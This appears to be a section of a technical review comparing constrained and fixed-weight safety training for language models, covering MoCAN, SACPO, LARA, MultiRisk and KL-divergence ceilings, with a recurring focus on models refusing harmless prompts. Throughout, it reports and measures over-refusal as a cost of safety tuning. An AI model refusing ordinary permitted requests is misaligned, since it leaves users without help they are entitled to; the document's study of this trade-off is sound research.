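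Tightening a cost limit may make a developer's model refuse more harmless prompts even if the rates of refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones are uncorrelated across released models. Suppose one developer can build a model that refuses 2% of harmless prompts and answers 10% of harmful ones, or a stricter model that refuses 10% and answers 2%. Another developer, with worse data, can build a model that refuses 10% and answers 20%, or one that refuses 20% and answers 10%. Both developers face a trade-off, but the correlation across all four models is almost exactly zero because the difference in quality between the developers offsets it.

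The audit can't show whether constrained training beats a fixed weight, because the models differ in their original training, data, safety methods and often size. Qwen-2.5-7B shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can have low rates of both failures on this test, but not which part of its training was responsible.

Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that post-training shapes these rates more than architecture or size does, because models from the same family behaved alike. The evidence for this is thin. Their statistical tests on a few generations of Llama and Qwen found no significant difference between the families (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful answers). Rates also varied within the Llama family, where Llama-3.1-8B refused only 3.67% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, a third of the rate for Llama-3-8B.

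The audit reports that Llama-3-8B refuses 4.22% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which is impossible with 250 prompts because each refusal adds 0.4 points. The figure matches 19 refusals out of 450, the total number of harmless and harmful prompts. If all 19 were refusals of harmless prompts, the correct rate would be 7.6%.

The audit's most useful finding for a sweep is that the two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their rates of harmful answers correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, a test built around hate speech, one judge's rate of harmful answers was 0.11% and the other's was 1.12%. A person checked 50 disagreements and reportedly agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. If the judges gave different labels every time, both counts can be right only if the check used broader categories than the original labels.

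Comparing two methods at equal harm depends on the harm measurement, which is the less reliable of the two. If a judge misses more harmful answers from one method than from the other, that method's whole curve shifts sideways, which can make it look better than it is. The developer should therefore redraw the curves with a second judge and with human labels for a sample of answers.

### What a paper should report

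To support a claim that a method reaches a better frontier, a paper should report:

- results at several cost limits and an equally thorough sweep of fixed weights, all from the same starting model and data;
- the KL divergence of each trained model from the reference model;
- repeated seeds, with error bars that cover both training runs and test prompts;
- separate results for ordinary, harmless-but-alarming and harmful prompts;
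- scores from judges that played no part in training, checked against human labels;
- rates of open refusals and of evasive answers;
- higher helpfulness or less over-refusal at matched levels of harm, by more than the error bars allow for.

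## Whether constrained methods beat a well-tuned fixed weight

Several experiments in this section compare a Safe RLHF model with a sweep of fixed weights, though none meets all of those reporting standards. Dai and colleagues reported in 2023 that their adaptive run beat all seven fixed weights they tried. Two teams starting from the same kind of model reported the opposite in 2024. In 2026, a third team found Safe RLHF ahead again.

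### Eight weights from a formula

Huang and colleagues turned the dual function into a training method called MoCAN. They sampled 128 Alpaca-7B replies per prompt, scored them with the reward and cost models released alongside Beaver-v1, and used the scores to compute the weight that should meet each of eight safety margins. A margin is the required fall in average cost relative to the starting model, so a margin of −1.4 lets the model become 1.4 points more harmful.

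MoCAN then trains one model at each weight with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reinforcement learning. The combined score r − λc determines, with some randomness, which of two replies is labelled better, and DPO raises that reply's probability relative to the other's. The weight λ stays constant throughout training, so MoCAN's curve is a sweep of fixed weights, even though each was chosen to meet a safety requirement.

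| Weight λ | Predicted gain in safety | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall inside the measured interval, and in the other two the model was slightly safer than predicted. But at the three largest weights, the middle of the interval is consistently 0.1 to 0.2 points below the prediction, so a developer with a strict requirement might narrowly miss it.

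Because λ is the amount of net reward given up per point of safety, we can also use the table to roughly estimate the loss along each stretch of the curve. The first 2.6 points of safety (from −1.42 to 1.20) reduce net reward by about 0.8 points, while the last 0.85 points (from 4.54 to 5.39) reduce it by about 1.4.

Measured helpfulness fell as the weight rose, both on the learned scores and in comparisons by GPT-4 Turbo. In those comparisons, Huang and colleagues found MoCAN the safest of the methods they tested at any given level of helpfulness. Those methods included Beaver-v1, the first-round Safe RLHF model, so an adaptive run was less safe than MoCAN's runs, which all used fixed weights, at the same level of helpfulness.

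That result doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because Beaver-v1 was trained with PPO and the MoCAN models with DPO. Details of the set-up affected the results even within the same study. A variant called PECAN replaces the reward and cost models with scores derived from two fine-tuned language models. In theory it should reach the same solutions, but it did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute to less accurate scores.

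The computed weight also depends on how many replies are sampled. With fewer than about 100 per prompt, it came out too large, especially for strict margins. A developer who samples fewer replies to save money would get a more cautious model than they asked for.

### Helpfulness first, then safety

SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues, trains for helpfulness and then for safety. It rests on a property of exponentials:

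$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\right)=\Big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\Big]\exp\!\left(-\frac{c}{\beta/\lambda}\right)$$

Apart from a constant for each prompt, the part in square brackets is the best model trained for helpfulness alone. Retraining that model for safety with a KL coefficient of β/λ should therefore give the same result as training once on r − λc, so each value of β/λ corresponds to a different fixed weight.

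Wachi and colleagues set β to 0.1 for the first step and tried a wide range of β/λ for the second. With DPO in both steps, the safety step made the model much more harmless and only slightly less helpful. GPT-4 rated the resulting models above Safe RLHF on both measures, and changing β/λ moved them along a curve of helpfulness against harmlessness. The fairest comparison is with Safe RLHF's Beaver-v1, which used data of the same quality and quantity, while Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 had more favourable data.

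The choice of algorithm also made a large difference. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad, worked well for the helpfulness step, but using it for the safety step gave much worse results than using DPO.

Both orders of the two steps should lead to the same optimum in theory. They usually gave comparable models in practice, but the gaps varied, and the setting with safety first and β/λ at 0.01 stood out. Wachi and colleagues suspect that the network couldn't represent the solution well or that DPO didn't fully reach it. A difference between adaptive and fixed runs could arise in the same way, even if they share a theoretical optimum.

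### Overshooting and averaging back

The P-SACPO variant deliberately uses too large a safety weight. The developer trains a helpful model, retrains it with β/λ at 0.01 (a safety weight of 10), and then averages the parameters of the two models. Wachi and colleagues gave the retrained model a 25%, 50% or 75% share of the average. The averaged models spanned a range of trade-offs with no further training, and they did better than averages of a helpfulness-only model and a safety-only model.

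The formula for the best policy suggests why. Suppose averaging the parameters has roughly the effect of averaging the models' log-probabilities. The reward term is the same in both of P-SACPO's models, so averaging leaves it unchanged, while the cost term is multiplied by the cautious model's share. A mix with a 25% share of a model trained at weight 10 then behaves like a model trained at weight 2.5. Averaging a helpfulness-only model with a safety-only one shrinks both terms, which has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty.

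In the worked example with β = 1, the overshot model has a weight of 2, while the safety-only model is trained on cost alone at the same weight.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful model | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Overshot model | nearly 100% | 99% |
| Log-probabilities averaged, 40% overshot model | 99% | 10% |
| Log-probabilities averaged, 30% safety-only model | 93% | 10% |
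| A random 40% of prompts sent to the overshot model | 40% | 40% |

Over-caution caused by too large a weight is therefore reversible, at least if the developer has kept the helpful model. The developer could build 20 averages in an afternoon, count how many harmless prompts each one refuses, and keep the best. By contrast, correcting the over-caution from an adaptive multiplier that overshoots requires further training.

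The real experiment is weaker evidence than the table because networks aren't linear and its results are win rates judged by GPT-4 rather than refusal counts. But it shows that a developer can find a usable weight after training without adapting it during training.

### Choosing among finished replies

Chittepu and colleagues tested fixed weights without changing the model. Their best-of-20 method, LARA, keeps the reply with the highest r − λc. They calculated λ beforehand from 20 replies to each of 2,000 prompts. To allow for differences between these prompts and later ones, they resampled the data 10,000 times and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting weights, which errs towards caution.

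With a cost limit of −4 for Llama-3.2-3B, this gave a weight of 0.6. In their sweep, smaller weights broke the limit, and larger ones met it but gave up helpfulness for no required gain in safety. The same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-3B and with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. The calculated weight isn't exactly at the boundary, however:

| Cost limit | Weight λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
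| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |

For most of these limits, the average cost is about 0.13 points lower than it needs to be. By interpolation between the rows, a weight of about 0.42 would have been enough for a limit of −4. The deliberate caution is small here, but it means that some weights below the calculated one would also have met the limit.

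The weight rises steeply under the strictest cost limits because there are no safer replies left to select. If a model refuses a prompt 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that none of its 20 replies is a refusal, and then no weight can select one. This limits how safe the selected replies can be, but it also protects users who ask harmless questions when the weight is too high.

Chittepu and colleagues then compared the method with fine-tuned models on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. On Llama, Safe RLHF had the best trade-off by both the learned scores and GPT-4o-mini's judgments. On the learned scores, selection at the calculated weight was more helpful than SafeDPO, which fine-tunes models without reinforcement learning, and about as harmless.

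Raising the weight from 0 to 0.6 and then to 2 clearly changed the learned scores but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Across all methods and weights, GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was mostly rating general quality, and they recommend the learned scores for judging the trade-off. But their own scorers and the evaluation scorers were trained on closely related data, so a gain that appears only in the learned scores may partly reflect errors the two sets of scorers share.

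### A budget for refusals

Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much finer sweep in *MultiRisk*, but on an output filter. Alpaca-7B answers a prompt, and the filter replaces the answer with a one-sentence refusal if any of three scores is too high. Two of the scores are Llama Guard 3's estimates of different kinds of harm. The third is perplexity, a measure of how unsure the model was of its own wording.

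Each filter has a limit on how much helpfulness may be lost to its refusals. Joshi and colleagues varied one limit at a time over 101 values, holding the other two fixed, and averaged the results over 10 random splits into 500 prompts for setting the thresholds and 500 for testing. The loss from each filter stayed close to its limit throughout. MultiRisk also reached a lower objective value than Learn then Test, an established method that corrects for testing many thresholds at once.

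The objective counts the unhelpfulness of answers that pass the filters, so refusing more can only lower it. Neither the objective nor the budgets measure harm directly. Learn then Test is more conservative about exceeding its budgets, so it uses less of them. MultiRisk's advantage comes from using more of its refusal budget, and the extra refusals may or may not suit users.

The experiment shows that a developer can hold refusals close to a chosen budget without retraining. It doesn't compare adaptive training with a fixed weight or report how many of the refused prompts were harmless.

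### Measuring the distance to the ceiling

Comparing two trained models can show which is better, but both could be far below the frontier. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, estimated the frontier itself for a single reward. For the best model at a given β, the average gain in reward over the reference model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

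This follows from the formula for the best policy, in which ln(π/π_ref) equals r/β minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Averaging that expression over each model's replies and subtracting one average from the other removes the constant.

A developer can find these values without training the best model. The method is to sample replies from the reference model and weight each one by exp(r/β). The weighted averages give the best model's reward and KL divergence, and repeating the calculation at different values of β traces the ceiling.

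Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this at Apple for a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model and a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter one. Keeping the best of N replies, with N as high as 10,000, came close to the ceiling at every KL divergence they measured. PPO stayed well below the ceiling, even after an extensive search for good settings, and so did GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each reply against others to the same prompt.

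They didn't study cost limits, but the same calculation should work with r − λc in place of r. For any trained model, the proof by Chittepu and colleagues implies that

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}\right]-\Big(\bar R-\lambda\bar C-\beta\bar K\Big)=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$$

where R̄, C̄ and K̄ are the trained model's average reward, cost and KL divergence from the reference model. The left side is the model's shortfall from the ceiling. It can never be negative, and it is zero only if the model matches the best policy for that weight.

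In the worked example with a limit of −5, the best model refuses 37.5% of harmless prompts and almost all harmful ones. Suppose a training run instead produces a model that refuses 43% of harmless prompts and 90% of harmful ones. Both models have an average cost of −5 and a KL divergence of 0.99, but the best model has an average reward of 2.00 and the other has 1.89. Better training could therefore have prevented some over-refusal without loosening the limit.

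This test could separate two explanations if applied to Safe RLHF. If the fixed-weight runs fell further short of the ceiling than the adaptive run, adapting the weight helped PPO train the model. If they fell equally short, the adaptive run had only found a better point.

The ceiling would be hard to estimate at the β of 0.1 used in these experiments. One extra point of score then multiplies a reply's weight by about 22,000, so the result for each prompt depends almost entirely on the few highest-scoring replies sampled. Monteiro Paes and colleagues usually needed up to 1,000 replies per prompt for a stable estimate, and more when β was small. With too few replies, the estimated ceiling is too low on average, and a good model could appear to exceed it.

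### Why the results conflict

| Comparison | Adaptive side | Fixed-weight side | Reported to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | PPO | PPO, seven weights | Adaptive |
| Huang and colleagues | PPO | DPO, eight weights | Fixed |
| Wachi and colleagues | PPO | DPO or KTO, in two steps | Fixed |
| Chittepu and colleagues | PPO | Best of 20 replies | Adaptive |

Only Dai and colleagues used the same kind of optimiser for both the constrained method and the fixed weight. In the other three comparisons, the training or selection method changed along with the treatment of the weight, and the evidence suggests that this matters a great deal. PPO fell far below the ceiling in Apple's tests even with a single reward and no multiplier. MoCAN and SACPO may therefore have beaten Safe RLHF because DPO suited this task better than PPO. Apple's researchers didn't test DPO, so DPO's distance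 from the ceiling is unknown.

Poor optimisation could also explain Dai and colleagues' result without contradicting duality. Under duality, an adaptive run can't beat the best possible model for every fixed weight. It could still beat the models that PPO actually produces at those weights, if changing λ during training helps PPO get closer to the frontier.

The coarse grid is another possible explanation. If MoCAN's table is a rough guide, Dai and colleagues' weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 correspond to safety gains of about 1.2, 3.8 and 5.4. The step from 0.5 to 1 alone covers more than a third of the range in safety gains between MoCAN's smallest and largest weights.

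A coarse grid can't fully explain the result if the adaptive model beat its nearest neighbours on both measures. When all three models are on the frontier, the middle one is safer than one neighbour and more helpful than the other, but it can't beat either on both. However, GPT-4 could have made it appear to do so by rating general quality in the seven-weight comparison, as GPT-4o-mini seems to have done in the LARA tests. The best-balanced model would then have scored highest on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

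The same concern applies to MoCAN and SACPO. Both use safety instructions based on Safe RLHF's, which also reward helpfulness, so a model that explains its refusals well could score higher on both helpfulness and safety without being less harmful.

Differences in KL divergence from the reference model probably explain much of the LARA result. Choosing the best of 20 replies can produce a divergence of at most ln 20 − 19/20, or about 2.05, while Safe RLHF has no such cap. Selection can therefore perform nearly as well as possible for its divergence, as Apple's results suggest, and still lose to a fine-tuned model with a higher divergence. None of the four comparisons matches the models on KL divergence.

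Chance could explain the smaller differences. Wachi and colleagues' helpfulness win rates have a standard error of about 4 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs. MoCAN's intervals also leave out that variation, because each weight has only one trained model.

Together, these results give little reason to think that adaptation itself reaches a better frontier, and are better evidence that the choice of optimiser matters more than whether the weight adapts. The strongest evidence for adaptation is the seven-weight comparison, which a finer grid with several seeds and a different judge could overturn.

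### Which results bear on over-refusal

Huang and colleagues, like Wachi and colleagues, measured helpfulness on ordinary requests from AlpacaEval. A model that refused many everyday questions would have lost these comparisons, so the results are some evidence that DPO at a suitable fixed weight doesn't cause widespread over-refusal. They aren't evidence about how it handles harmless questions that look alarming.

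MoCAN's scores from the learned models and all of the LARA results come from safety datasets full of harmful requests, so a fall in helpfulness on those datasets isn't evidence of over-refusal. Apple's experiments measured reward and KL divergence but not refusals.

The missing test would take little compute or labelling. Huang and colleagues published their code, and each MoCAN model took about 15 hours to train on one GPU, so retraining all eight would take about five days. Asking those models and Beaver-v1 the 250 harmless questions in XSTest would produce 2,250 replies, few enough for people to label.
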